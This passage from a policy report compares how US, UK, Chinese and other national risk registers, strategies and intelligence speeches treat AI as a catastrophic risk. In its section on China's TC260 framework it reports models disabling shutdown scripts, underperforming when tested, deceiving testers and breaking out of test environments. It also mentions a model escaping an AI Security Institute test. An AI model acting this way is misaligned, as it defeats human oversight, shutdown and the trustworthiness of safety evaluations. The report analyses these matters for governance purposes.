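Willis and colleagues defended the choice by arguing that the evidence on AI and several other risks was too thin to support confidence in any probability. They also argued that the six risks arise in such different ways that comparing them by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal". They hoped that describing how each catastrophe could unfold would help officials find points at which to intervene.

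The assessment's argument is convincing against giving a single precise figure for AI, but less convincing against giving a range, since it reports one for nuclear war that runs from negligible to over 80%. A similarly wide range for AI would have shown Congress how much experts disagreed and provided a baseline for the next assessment.

The decision not to discuss recovery is harder to defend now. For each risk, the team listed ways to prevent it, limit the damage and recover. For supervolcanoes they even included untested ideas such as tents in the stratosphere to contain erupted material. But for AI they marked response and recovery as "not applicable" because the possible pathways were too uncertain. They did recommend keeping the ability to modify AI systems or return them to an earlier version, which in practice would be a large part of any response.

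Governments can also plan for the consequences that different emergencies share, even when it is uncertain how those emergencies would arise. Other RAND researchers, including Jackson as well as Somani and colleagues, have since called for more preparation and resilience.

### The strategy and exercise that were meant to follow

Besides the assessment, Congress ordered the Secretary to add an annex to each of the Federal Interagency Operational Plans, which federal agencies share for emergencies. Each annex must contain a strategy for meeting the population's basic needs after a catastrophe.

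In the U.S. Code, Congress told the planners to assume that several levels of critical infrastructure have failed, state and local governments are largely unable to function, and the armed forces can't help much. A large AI-enabled attack on infrastructure could produce these conditions, so the strategy might be useful in an AI emergency even if the planners never considered one.

FEMA must test the strategy in a national exercise within a year of the annex being added, and the Secretary must report to Congress within a year of the exercise. But Congress set no deadline for the annex itself, so if nobody writes it, the other two deadlines never take effect.

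The annex requirement was still in force in September 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Enhanced Catastrophic Incident Annex*. It isn't clear whether officials have written any of the annexes or held the exercise. FEMA also has little capacity for extra work. In August 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that FEMA had "critically low staffing" and was at risk of failure, as Frank (2026) reported in *GAO: FEMA faces ‘critically low staffing’ after Trump cuts*.

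The next assessment is due around the end of 2033. A ten-year cycle is reasonable for supervolcanoes, but AI changed enough in the three years after RAND's literature search that parts of the study are out of date. The Act doesn't prevent an earlier update, and a short one covering only AI and engineered pandemics would probably be more useful than another full study of all six risks.

### The planned US national risk register

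In March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a National Resilience Strategy and a National Risk Register (Rubin, *President Trump Issues Executive Order Calling on State and Local Governments*, 2025). *Executive Order Category Rationale*, an online summary by Fetaverse, says the register should identify and quantify risks to national infrastructure. Officials had 240 days to create it, until 13 November 2025, according to BillTrack50's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*.

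As of December 2026, the White House doesn't appear to have published the register. Officials may have completed one for internal use, but there is no public evidence of whether it includes AI. The order itself, the White House's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025), lists cyber attacks, wildfires, hurricanes and space weather as examples of risks. AI could still be included under cyber attacks, as it is in the UK.

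FEMA publishes a National Risk Index, which communities use to find out their risk from natural disasters, as GAO's *Disaster Risk* explains. The index therefore isn't a substitute for a register that covers cyber attacks or AI.

The order also treats preparedness as mainly a job for states, local governments and individuals. That suits wildfires and hurricanes, where local officials know the roads, shelters and people at risk, but not a failing AI model that organisations in all 50 states use, because a county emergency manager has no power over the developer. If officials include AI in the register, they will have to quantify the risk, which RAND's team thought the evidence couldn't support.

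## What do national security strategies and threat reports say about AI?

The latest US National Security Strategy presents AI as an asset the country must not lose to rivals. US intelligence agencies focus on competition with China and on how adversaries use AI. The heads of MI5 and MI6, Britain's domestic and foreign intelligence agencies, have gone further and warned that AI systems could themselves become a danger. None of them has published a probability for an AI catastrophe, so readers can't compare their statements directly with risk register scores.

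### How these documents differ from registers

Because strategies set priorities and threat reports concentrate on adversaries, an accident that nobody planned doesn't fit easily into either.

Strategies are also selective on purpose. The Trump administration's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) says that a strategy must "evaluate, sort, and prioritize" and that "to focus on everything is to focus on nothing". Adding a priority to a strategy weakens the others, whereas officials can add a risk to a register without implying that the rest matter less.

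Likelihoods are rare in these documents, but intelligence chiefs sometimes give them. In an October 2026 speech, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said that a terrorist attack on the UK was "highly likely", according to CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026). He gave no such estimate for AI, although much of the speech was about it. MI5 has decades of terrorism cases to work from, but almost no cases in which an AI system acted on its own.

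### The US strategy treats AI as something to win

The 2025 strategy presents AI as a source of American power. One of the administration's five "core, vital national interests" abroad is that US technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, "drive the world forward". The administration wants cheap energy partly to keep the country's lead in AI. It also names AI among the technologies that will decide the future of military power.

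The administration doesn't discuss what might happen if an AI system failed or escaped control. Its closest statement is a general wish for infrastructure that can withstand natural disasters, foreign threats and any other events that might harm Americans, which is broad enough to cover a faulty AI model as well as a burst dam.

This omission is good evidence that AI accidents were not a top foreign policy priority in November 2025, but weak evidence about how likely officials thought such accidents were. The strategy is about foreign policy, and in it the administration objects to the habit of mentioning every issue "on the assumption that any oversight signifies a blind spot or a snub".

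The emphasis on winning is also older than the current AI boom. In its 2017 strategy, the first Trump administration listed AI among the technologies the US should prioritise and warned that rivals could combine it with personal data to improve their spying. President Biden's 2022 strategy included "trusted artificial intelligence" in a list of military investments.

The US government's fullest discussion of AI as a hazard was in a national security memorandum that Biden signed in October 2024. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, called it the first US strategy for "harnessing the power and managing the risks of AI" (*Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, 2024). In it, Biden told the US AI Safety Institute to test whether models could help with cyber attacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and whether they could take harmful actions autonomously.

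More recent US documents focus mainly on the danger that others will steal American technology. In an August paper, the White House (2026) wrote that potential adversaries were trying to steal American intellectual property, sensitive data and emerging technologies.

### The US intelligence assessments

The Director of National Intelligence gives Congress an Annual Threat Assessment on behalf of all the US intelligence agencies. In 2023 the agencies warned that new technologies, particularly AI and biotechnology, were spreading faster than companies and governments could prevent dangerous outcomes. The warning applied to anyone using the technology, though the agencies didn't describe a specific AI disaster.

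By 2025 the agencies mainly wrote about AI in connection with China. They judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the US as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. They also thought the Chinese military probably planned to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to create fake news and imitate real people online.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence released its next Annual Threat Assessment on 18 March 2026 (*DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026). Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) calls AI a "major subtheme" of the assessment and says the agencies covered AI's use in combat and its economic importance but not disinformation. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, reads the assessment as treating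 AI, quantum computing and advanced chips as the main components of national power, with China as the leading competitor.

Kozlowskyj expected the assessment to pressure the government to reconsider cuts to research budgets and invest more in AI and chips. Such spending is a reasonable response to a rival who might get ahead, but it would do little to help an emergency planner who needs to know how hospitals would cope if an AI model failed.

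The analysts probably didn't choose the subjects entirely on their own. In her statement to the Senate, Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, praised the National Security Strategy and said that the assessment followed a set structure of priorities (Gabbard, 2026). If those priorities came from the strategy, as seems likely, the agencies were working from a document that included no AI hazard. A risk that the White House leaves out of its strategy could then also be missing from the threat assessment, however strong the evidence for it.

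### The Gladstone report

In 2022 the State Department gave Gladstone AI, a small US company, a $250,000 contract for a study that treated AI as a danger in itself. The resulting report, *Defense in Depth* (2024), drew on conversations with more than 200 people, including government officials, outside experts and staff at leading AI companies.

Gladstone's report described two main dangers. People could use AI as a weapon, for example in a cyber or biological attack, and developers could lose control of an advanced system. The report warned that in the worst case AI could pose an "extinction-level threat to the human species". According to the report, competition between AI companies made both dangers worse, because a company that slowed down to improve safety could lose its lead.

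Their proposals were drastic for the time. They wanted Congress to make it illegal to train AI models with more than a certain amount of computing power without government permission. They suggested that the government consider banning companies from publishing the inner workings of powerful models, possibly with prison sentences for offenders.

The method was much better for finding out what insiders feared than for measuring risk. The authors informally asked some company employees to estimate the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. The answers ranged from 4% to 20%, and the authors cautioned that the estimates were probably biased. No such incident happened that year, but this is little evidence of who was right, because even the highest estimate implied an 80% chance of no incident, compared with 96% for the lowest.

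Greg Allen, an AI policy expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told TIME that the US government was extremely unlikely to adopt the proposed limit on training. The report carried a disclaimer that it did not reflect the State Department's views, so it isn't a US government assessment, although people often cite it as one. RAND's study for the Department of Homeland Security, published later in 2024, is closer to a government assessment and is far more cautious about loss of control.

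### The task force and the accord with AI companies

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a voluntary accord with AI companies, and on 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Both could affect how the US assesses AI. Jay Clayton, the current Director of National Intelligence, leads the task force, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

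Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. Clayton is responsible for both the task force and the next Annual Threat Assessment, so the auditors' findings could in principle inform the assessment, though it isn't clear that intelligence analysts will see them. Confirming that a company follows its own rules also doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe is.

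Future US documents will also be harder to compare with older ones because of a change in terminology. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as the term for AI in general. If the phrase appears often in the 2027 assessment, that won't necessarily mean the agencies have become more worried about AI that is smarter than people.

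### The UK strategy and MI5's warnings

British strategies used to resemble American ones in this respect. The 2021 Integrated Review aimed for strategic advantage through science and technology, and its March 2023 update named AI as one of five priority technologies. The June 2025 National Security Strategy discusses AI largely as part of building up the country's own capabilities, though it also relies on the AI Security Institute (AISI) to study the risks.

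British intelligence chiefs sometimes talk about AI in competitive terms too. In May 2026 Anne Keast-Butler, director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, said the UK and its allies had a narrowing window to stay ahead on technology, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Chief Urges Action as AI Reshapes Cyber Threats*.

MI5's annual speeches show the clearest change. MI5's summary of the November 2022 speech, published with *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update* (2022), mentions terrorism, Russia, China and Iran, but not AI. MI5's introduction to the October 2025 speech, *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (2025), still highlights terrorism and fast-rising threats from states, but McCallum said a good deal about AI in the speech itself.

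Insurance Journal (2025) reported that McCallum described terrorists using AI for propaganda and to research targets, states using it to manipulate elections and improve cyber attacks, and the security services using it in their own work. He then raised a separate problem, "potential future risks from non-human, autonomous AI systems", which might evade human control. According to The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI*, he said that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios" but that it would be "reckless" to ignore the potential harm, and that work on the problem had begun.

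McCallum's warning was unusual for a security service because it involved no human adversary. He added that AI might never "mean" harm. The register's cyber entries assume an attacker with intent, so they don't cover harm that nobody intended.

Three months later a Labour peer quoted the warning in the House of Lords and urged ministers to start talking to other countries about safety controls. According to Westminster Brief, the minister replied that the government took AISI's research very seriously and that the UK already worked with many other countries, but thought the vast majority of AI should be regulated "at the point of use". That approach suits a hiring tool or a medical device, but it is harder to apply to a system that causes problems during testing, before it is in use.

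### What MI5 and MI6 added in late 2026

McCallum spoke more strongly on 13 October 2026, after the summer's incidents with AI agents. *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) quotes McCallum as saying that people had "no experience of facing an actor which is smarter than we are". The word "actor" puts AI where a threat report usually puts a hostile state or terrorist group. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) likewise distinguishes AI as a risk in itself from people's misuse of it.

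Most of the evidence McCallum cited still concerned misuse. MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and attack methods. McCallum worried most about AI helping people with biological weapons, which had not happened yet. CNN reported a particular concern that "comparatively low sophistication actors" could become more capable if governments failed to put effective guardrails in place.

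Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, was more concerned about well-resourced groups and states. Constantin quotes her as saying that AI "amplifies expertise that is already there" and that information is only part of what an attacker needs, a point UK officials also made in 2023. The two views lead to different scores. If Lentzos is right, AI mostly makes a few capable attackers more dangerous, and the owner of a register entry should worry about the larger attack scenarios. McCallum's concern implies that the number of possible attackers would grow, which would make small attacks more likely as well.

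McCallum also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5. Its staff will draw on experts from AISI, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre to produce assessments from all available sources, as Khanna reported in *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026). McCallum wants it to "separate the bluster from the realities" and give departments a single agreed view. MI5 already has similar centres for terrorism and state threats. An agreed view could help the UK's risk owners, who now have to work out for themselves how much AI changes each score. But if that view is wrong, every department that relies on it will repeat the error, so the centre would need to record disagreements between its experts.

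The most recent statement is from Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, who told a conference in Doha on 5 December 2026 that the agency was tracking "potentially catastrophic risks", according to the Associated Press' *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026). These included rogue actors using AI to develop chemical, biological or autonomous weapons, or to attack infrastructure and the cryptography that protects the global economy.

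Metreweli also called recursive self-improvement "imminent" and said there had to be ways to keep AI from outpacing people's ability to oversee or control it. Six days earlier, AISI's directors had made a weaker claim about timing, writing only that fully automated recursive self-improvement had come a lot closer. MI6 says it has close contact with AI companies and an "unusual and privileged view" of the technology, so Metreweli may know things the public doesn't. But a risk assessor can't do much with the word "imminent" without a date or the evidence behind it.

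Readers can also cite these speeches selectively. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) cited McCallum's October speech for its comments on rogue actors' interest in AI but not for its warning about AI as an actor, although the report discussed loss of control separately. It also found that the UK had not defined which AI harms were acceptable or what the thresholds for risk were. Speeches by intelligence chiefs are unlikely to define these.

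### France, Japan and Australia

Other governments' documents mostly resemble the American ones. France's 2025 National Strategic Review treats AI mainly as a technology in which France and Europe need their own capabilities, and as something that makes it easier to manipulate information. Japan adopted its current security strategy in December 2022, about two weeks after the release of ChatGPT. The accompanying defence strategy included plans to use AI to analyse information and speed up military decisions.

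In a February 2025 forecast of threats up to 2030, Mike Burgess, the head of Australia's domestic security agency ASIO, said he expected AI to enable disinformation and deepfakes that would erode trust in institutions. This is a serious warning about misuse, but AI systems that act outside human control get much less attention in all three countries' documents than in MI5's recent speeches.

### What changed after 2023

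| Document or speech | AI as an asset | AI as a tool for adversaries | AI as a danger in itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| US strategy, 2017 | yes | yes | no |
| US memorandum on AI, 2024 | yes | yes | yes |
| US strategy, 2025 | yes | no | no |
| MI5 speech, 2025 | yes | yes | yes, as a possible future risk |
| MI5 speech, 2026 | yes | yes | yes |
| MI6 speech, 2026 | yes | yes | yes |

AI became more prominent in both Britain and the US after 2023, but for different reasons. British intelligence agencies added a new kind of danger to their concerns about states and terrorists. The US position has depended a lot on who was president. The Biden administration added the same kind of danger in 2024, while the Trump administration's strategy and threat assessment returned to an older emphasis on rivalry.

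The change in Britain is also mostly in speeches. An intelligence chief can respond to the summer's incidents within weeks, but the government's written strategy still dates from June 2025, before any of them happened.

### Does treating AI as a race make it seem less dangerous?

Critics of the American approach argue that a government trying to win an AI race will play down AI's dangers. The 2025 strategy fits this claim well, because it mentions no hazards from AI even though AI is among the administration's most important interests. The 2026 threat assessment fits too, since AI became more prominent in it largely as a field of competition with China.

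But four months before the strategy, the same administration had published a plan called *Winning the Race*, which openly treated AI as a race. Even so, the plan gives priority to research on how AI models work, tests of what they can do, national security assessments and biosecurity, according to the summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*. Biden's 2024 memorandum also combined the aim of leading the world in AI with tests for dangerous behaviour. Gladstone's report even argued that the race made the danger greater.

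Two other factors partly explain the omission. The strategy covers foreign policy, so a domestic AI accident isn't an obvious subject for it. The administration also leaves out or rejects hazards unrelated to a technology race, such as climate change, which it dismisses as a "disastrous" ideology.

Disinformation is a more puzzling case. In the strategy, the administration says it wants to protect the country from "destructive propaganda and influence operations", but the intelligence agencies left disinformation out of their assessment a few months later. Wanting to win a race with China would, if anything, be a reason to include Chinese disinformation. Domestic politics is a more likely explanation, since the administration has often accused officials of censorship for their work on disinformation.

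So the texts support a narrower version of the critics' claim. Governments that see AI as a race still discuss its dangers, but mostly those that involve a rival, such as theft, cyber attacks and foreign weapons. An accident at an American company involves no foreign culprit, so it is easy to leave out. Metreweli said in the speech, "A model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere." If that is true, a country could win the race and still be harmed by an accident.

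## How does China treat AI as a national security risk?

China's leaders count AI among the fields of national security, alongside biosecurity and cyberspace. Since 2024, the country's cybersecurity standards committee has published a new account of AI's dangers every September, and the latest covers models that resist shutdown. But China publishes no scores for comparing the risk from AI with that of a pandemic or a flood, and political content has been the main concern behind its binding AI rules. Readers can therefore take these documents as evidence of real worry about a catastrophe or as an extension of political control.

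### The holistic national security concept

China's "holistic" concept of national security, which Xi Jinping introduced in April 2014, now covers threats from AI, as well as cyberspace, biosecurity and public health (The Diplomat, 2025). The original list of eleven fields went well beyond defence and intelligence to include the economy, culture and ecology, and officials have added more since.

These fields don't all have the same weight. The stated aim is the security of the people, but the "fundamental task" is political security, which means upholding the Communist Party's leadership and the socialist system. A flood of AI-written rumours about the leadership could therefore be a serious national security problem even if nobody died. In the UK's method, by contrast, public outrage is only part of one of seven impact dimensions.

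The Chinese government (2025) explained the concept in a national security white paper in May 2025. The preface begins "Among the great matters of state, security is essential" (translation from the Jamestown Foundation's *White Paper Offers Chinese Wisdom at the Crossroads of History*). The government also writes that it opposes "overstretching" national security, even though its own concept includes many fields. It seems to be criticizing foreign governments, since in the same passage it rejects pressure on other countries "in the name of security". The white paper is a statement of doctrine, so it is closer to a Western security strategy than to a risk register.

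Xi's statements on AI combine ambition with caution. The state news agency Xinhua (2025) reported that at a Politburo study session in April 2025 he called AI a strategic technology and told officials to concentrate on advanced chips and basic software, where China was behind. In July 2026 he told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

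Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, gave the most detailed recent warning from a security chief in September 2026. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen wrote that hostile forces were using generative AI to spread political rumours and foreign spies were using it to collect state data and trade secrets. Chen also thought advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure, much as US agencies worry about Chinese AI. Chen proposed a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warnings.

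### Version 1.0 of the AI framework

China's fullest official account of AI risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance rather than law. It comes from the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes many of the country's technical standards for AI and works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) divides risks into two groups. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as poisoned training data or outputs that nobody can explain. Application risks come from how people use AI, and the framework sorts them into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. It covers risks as different as "information cocoons", in which people see only what suits their tastes, and other countries cutting off China's supply of chips and software.

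TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to make and use missiles and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. To counter this risk, it recommended that developers keep sensitive data from these fields out of training and get better at tracing how customers ultimately use AI systems.

The last risk on the list, under ethics, was loss of control. TC260 wrote that AI might in future acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. The two technical measures for ethical risks were a poor match for this. One dealt with discrimination, and the other was to set up emergency controls on AI in important sectors, such as government and critical infrastructure.

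Elsewhere in the document, TC260 said developers should be able to return commercial products to an earlier version, and important users should be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. It also called for emergency plans and drills for AI incidents. It recommended grading AI systems and registering those above a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity, but it didn't define any grades.

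### What version 2.0 added

Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, found that the new version covered nearly thirty risks and went much further into catastrophic ones than the first version.

TC260 added a third group, derivative risks, for the wider effects of AI on society and the environment, such as lost jobs and higher energy use. It also wrote more about weapons, now describing a "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" and warning that terrorists could get weapons knowledge through retrieval, in which a model looks up outside documents before it answers. The main countermeasure was still to exclude sensitive data from training, which can't fully solve the problem because a model can retrieve documents it never saw in training.

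The loss-of-control scenario also became more specific. TC260 wrote that AI could make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, then gather resources and seek power. The committee added "trusted application, preventing loss of control" to its governing principles and wanted humans to keep the final decision at critical stages. For extreme situations, it proposed "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" to stop a system immediately.

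Off switches are less useful for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight. According to Sheehan and Singer, Version 2.0 was the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of such models. They were not satisfied with its proposal to address these risks by strengthening the assessment of inherited security flaws.

TC260 also made severity grading more concrete by setting out five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, explains in its summary, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, that the level depends on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. The same model could therefore be low-risk when it recommends restaurants and much higher-risk when it helps run a power grid. Within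 ten days of the framework's release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal grading standard.

### Version 3.0 and the AI agents

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026. In the preface, the committee writes that AI is already showing signs of speeding up its own development through recursive self-improvement, and that people should be alert to whether the speed and direction of this progress will go beyond what they can foresee and control.

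The biggest change is in how TC260 classifies misbehaving models. In 2024 it listed loss of control under ethics, as a distant possibility. In 2026 it still lists AI escaping human control among the derivative risks, but it also lists related behaviour as an ordinary defect of models, alongside false outputs and weak safeguards. This behaviour includes taking permissions the model wasn't given, deceiving its testers, hiding its real abilities and refusing instructions.

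A box in the text gives examples from industry reports. Some models changed or disabled shutdown scripts to keep running. Some deliberately performed worse when they noticed they were being tested. Others broke out of test environments and into real systems to improve their scores. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt AI systems and to trust safety tests. The examples are a big step from the 2024 text because they describe behaviour that engineers can test for, such as disabling a shutdown script, rather than an eventual bid for power, which they cannot.

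TC260 also gives AI agents and embodied AI, such as robots and driverless vehicles, their own headings. One of the risks is close to a scenario an emergency planner could use. When warehouse robots, a fleet of vehicles or the machines on a production line work together, one failure could spread and paralyse the whole system. In cyberspace, an agent with a legitimate task could decide by itself to attack a computer system, which in serious cases could cause a large incident without warning.

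| | Version 1.0, 2024 | Version 2.0, 2025 | Version 3.0, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of risk | inherent and application | adds derivative risks | the same three, with new headings for agents and embodied AI |
| Loss of control | a future ethical risk | a possible sudden leap in intelligence | also a present defect, with reported examples |
| Severity | recommends grading systems | five levels | an appendix on grading |
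| Notable safeguards | emergency plans and drills | circuit breakers | an appendix on managing agents' risks |

TC260 has updated this framework every year, much more often than the UK plans to update its Chronic Risks Analysis. The faster schedule suits AI better, although yearly updates could still miss a lot.

### How much of this binds companies?

In *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), by the state broadcaster's CCTV News, Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar in Beijing, said that the framework isn't mandatory but that regulators can use it to assess companies. Officials also turn parts of it into standards. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry out the framework. Some of those standards, which cover the labelling of AI-generated content, have since taken effect.

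In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents. According to The Straits Times, they require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and say users should keep the final decision over what an agent does. They are the clearest example so far of the framework's concern with control appearing in more specific rules.

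In July 2026, officials were developing a state-led safety benchmark for more familiar problems, such as data leaks and false outputs, according to Richard Chen (2026) in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*.

### AI in China's emergency plans

China's Emergency Response Law (NPC Standing Committee, *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法*, 2024) and National Emergency Response Plan determine who takes charge in a disaster. The Party and government issued the plan in February 2025 to replace one from 2005.

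Under the law, an emergency is a sudden event that causes or could cause serious harm to society and needs an urgent response. Emergencies fall into four classes: natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and public security incidents such as terrorism. The plan's list of accidents, printed in Zhengzhou Daily (2025), includes cybersecurity, network data and information security incidents, along with oil spills and nuclear accidents. The list doesn't name AI, but the plan gives only the main examples in each class, so this is weak evidence that planners have left AI out.

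Officials would probably classify an AI incident by its effects. If an AI agent shut down a city's water supply, they could treat the shutdown as a cybersecurity incident or as a failure of public facilities. The law's duties of prevention, monitoring, warning, rescue and rebuilding would then apply whatever the cause. The central leadership responds to "especially major" emergencies, and local governments are mostly responsible for events in their areas. Neither the definition nor the four classes create a special duty for AI, such as requiring a developer to withdraw a model.

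China's planners classify cybersecurity incidents as accidents, which could help when an AI agent breaks into a system. Unlike British officials, they may not have to determine whether anyone intended an attack before deciding which plan to use.

China's definition of an emergency covers only sudden events, so it excludes slower harms such as lost jobs or growing dependence on AI. The UK likewise doesn't count these harms as acute risks.

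Emergency officials also use AI. A senior official said in Jiang (2025), *China's emergency management authorities step up use of AI model*, that a model called Jiu'an serves as the "intelligent brain" of the national emergency command headquarters. If it gave bad advice during an earthquake, it would worsen a disaster that AI did not cause.

### Why the Chinese grades can't rank AI against other disasters

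China has two relevant scales, both unlike the UK's matrix. The Emergency Response Law sorts natural disasters, accidents and public health incidents into four grades based on factors such as the harm to society and the area affected. TC260's five levels depend on an AI system's intelligence, use and scale.

The word "major" therefore means different things for floods and for AI. A flood's grade describes the severity of an event, while an AI risk level mostly measures how much could go wrong with a type of system. Neither includes a probability. Chinese officials may rank these risks internally, but no public matrix places AI beside pandemics, earthquakes or war.

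### Fear of catastrophe or political control?

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so readers can't tell from the titles of these documents which one officials care about more. Changes in the texts are part of the case that officials are really concerned about catastrophe. In 2024 TC260 promised timely action on risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. By 2026 it had added risks to human survival and development, and it called for research into shared rules on "catastrophic risks".

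Experts close to the process describe the same shift. According to Sheehan and Singer, Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that version 2.0 of the framework had brought existential risks into policy considerations. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote in a commentary on the CAC's website that the framework was meant to protect, among other things, humanity's long-term survival, according to China Daily (2025). The CAC probably would not have published the commentary if it saw this as a fringe view. The idea also appears at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, but only in academic work. Weng (2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, uses the Chernobyl accident as a metaphor for an AI disaster and proposes planning for worst cases.

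Sheehan and Singer considered whether the framework was diplomatic messaging and concluded that its main audience was domestic. Their reasons were that the first version had led to Chinese standards and that the CAC released the second at a domestic cybersecurity event, although a major UN meeting was a week away. Some of the framework's concern for humanity could still be diplomacy, since TC260 also publishes it in English and such concern makes a good impression abroad.

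The evidence for the political reading is also strong. China's binding AI rules have aimed mainly to control politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. Chen Yixin's article fits that pattern. The translator David Cowhig (2026) describes the underlying fear that AI could produce convincing, apparently human arguments so cheaply that they threaten the Party's hold on power. In China Daily's account, Chen's long list of dangers doesn't include AI escaping human control.

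The terminology for catastrophic AI risk is also less developed. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), by researchers at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of "loss of control" for AI in Chinese-language work, and British officials have only recently offered one. Without an established definition, it is hard to write a binding rule against loss of control.

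The two readings are partly compatible. An AI system that escaped human control would also escape the Party's, as Sheehan and Singer point out, so a government that cared only about its own survival would still have a reason to prevent it. But the political motive does less to protect against other risks. It gives officials little reason to prefer a safe model to a dangerous one if both avoid forbidden subjects, and it could lead them to spend most of their testing effort on what models say about politics.

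The official priorities also limit how much either concern can influence policy. In version 3.0, TC260 still calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority", although it says development and security deserve equal emphasis. Chinese models can also have the problems TC260 describes. In August 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the limits of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute.

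A binding law would be much better evidence of China's priorities than another framework. A foreign ministry official said in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. If the law requires companies to test whether models can help with weapons or resist shutdown before releasing them, it will be much easier to argue that China treats AI as a catastrophic risk. The sections on human survival will look more like statements of principle if the law mainly adds to the rules on content.

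## How do other countries and the European Union rank AI?

Switzerland, Ireland and the Netherlands all discuss AI in their national assessments, but none of them scores it. The Government of Ireland's *National Risk Assessment 2024* (2024) lists AI as a separate risk. The Dutch National Network of Safety and Security Analysts' *National Security Trend Analysis 2024* (2025) covers it as a technology, apart from the main threats. Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection (BABS) analysed 44 hazards for its *Katastrophen und Notlagen Schweiz 2025* (2026), but AI isn't one of them.

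The three assessments in this section are worth comparing because their methods are so different. They can't show what is typical, because Canada, Germany, Sweden and other countries also publish national assessments.

| | Switzerland | Ireland | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | national risk analysis, 2026 | strategic risk assessment, 2024 | trend analysis, 2024 |
| Responsible | civil protection office | prime minister's office | research bodies and intelligence services |
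| Horizon | hazards that could appear within 10 years | none given in the list | security strategy runs from 2023 to 2029 |
| Form of AI's entry | a trend that affects other hazards | a risk of its own | a technology, in a separate part |
| AI's score | none | none | none |
| Top-ranked risk | pandemic | risks grouped by subject | threats grouped by theme |

### How Switzerland puts a price on disasters

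Swiss officials start with a catalogue of 107 hazards, including hailstorms and hostage-taking, and choose some of them for detailed analysis. Under the Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026), a hazard can qualify if it has already caused a disaster in Switzerland, if it has caused major damage abroad and could plausibly do the same in Switzerland, or if it only has the potential to cause a disaster, as a solar storm does.

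For each hazard, officials outline a "significant", a "major" and an "extreme" scenario. They describe in detail and score only the major one, so that they compare all hazards at a similar level of severity. The office considers the extreme scenarios "barely conceivable" in Switzerland. If officials added AI, an irreversible loss of control would probably count as extreme and so get no score.

About 265 experts helped with the latest analysis, 68% of them from public bodies, 26% from business and 6% from science. They used the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see the rest of the group's and can then revise their own. They assessed damage on 12 indicators, including deaths, harm to ecosystems, supply disruptions and loss of trust in the authorities.

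The office then converts all of this damage into Swiss francs. One death counts as CHF 7.4 million, up from CHF 6.2 million in the previous edition. To rank accidents and natural disasters, officials multiply the total damage by how often they expect the event, which gives an expected damage per year:

| Hazard | Expected frequency | Total damage | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | once in about 30 years | CHF 100–300 billion | about CHF 8.8 billion |
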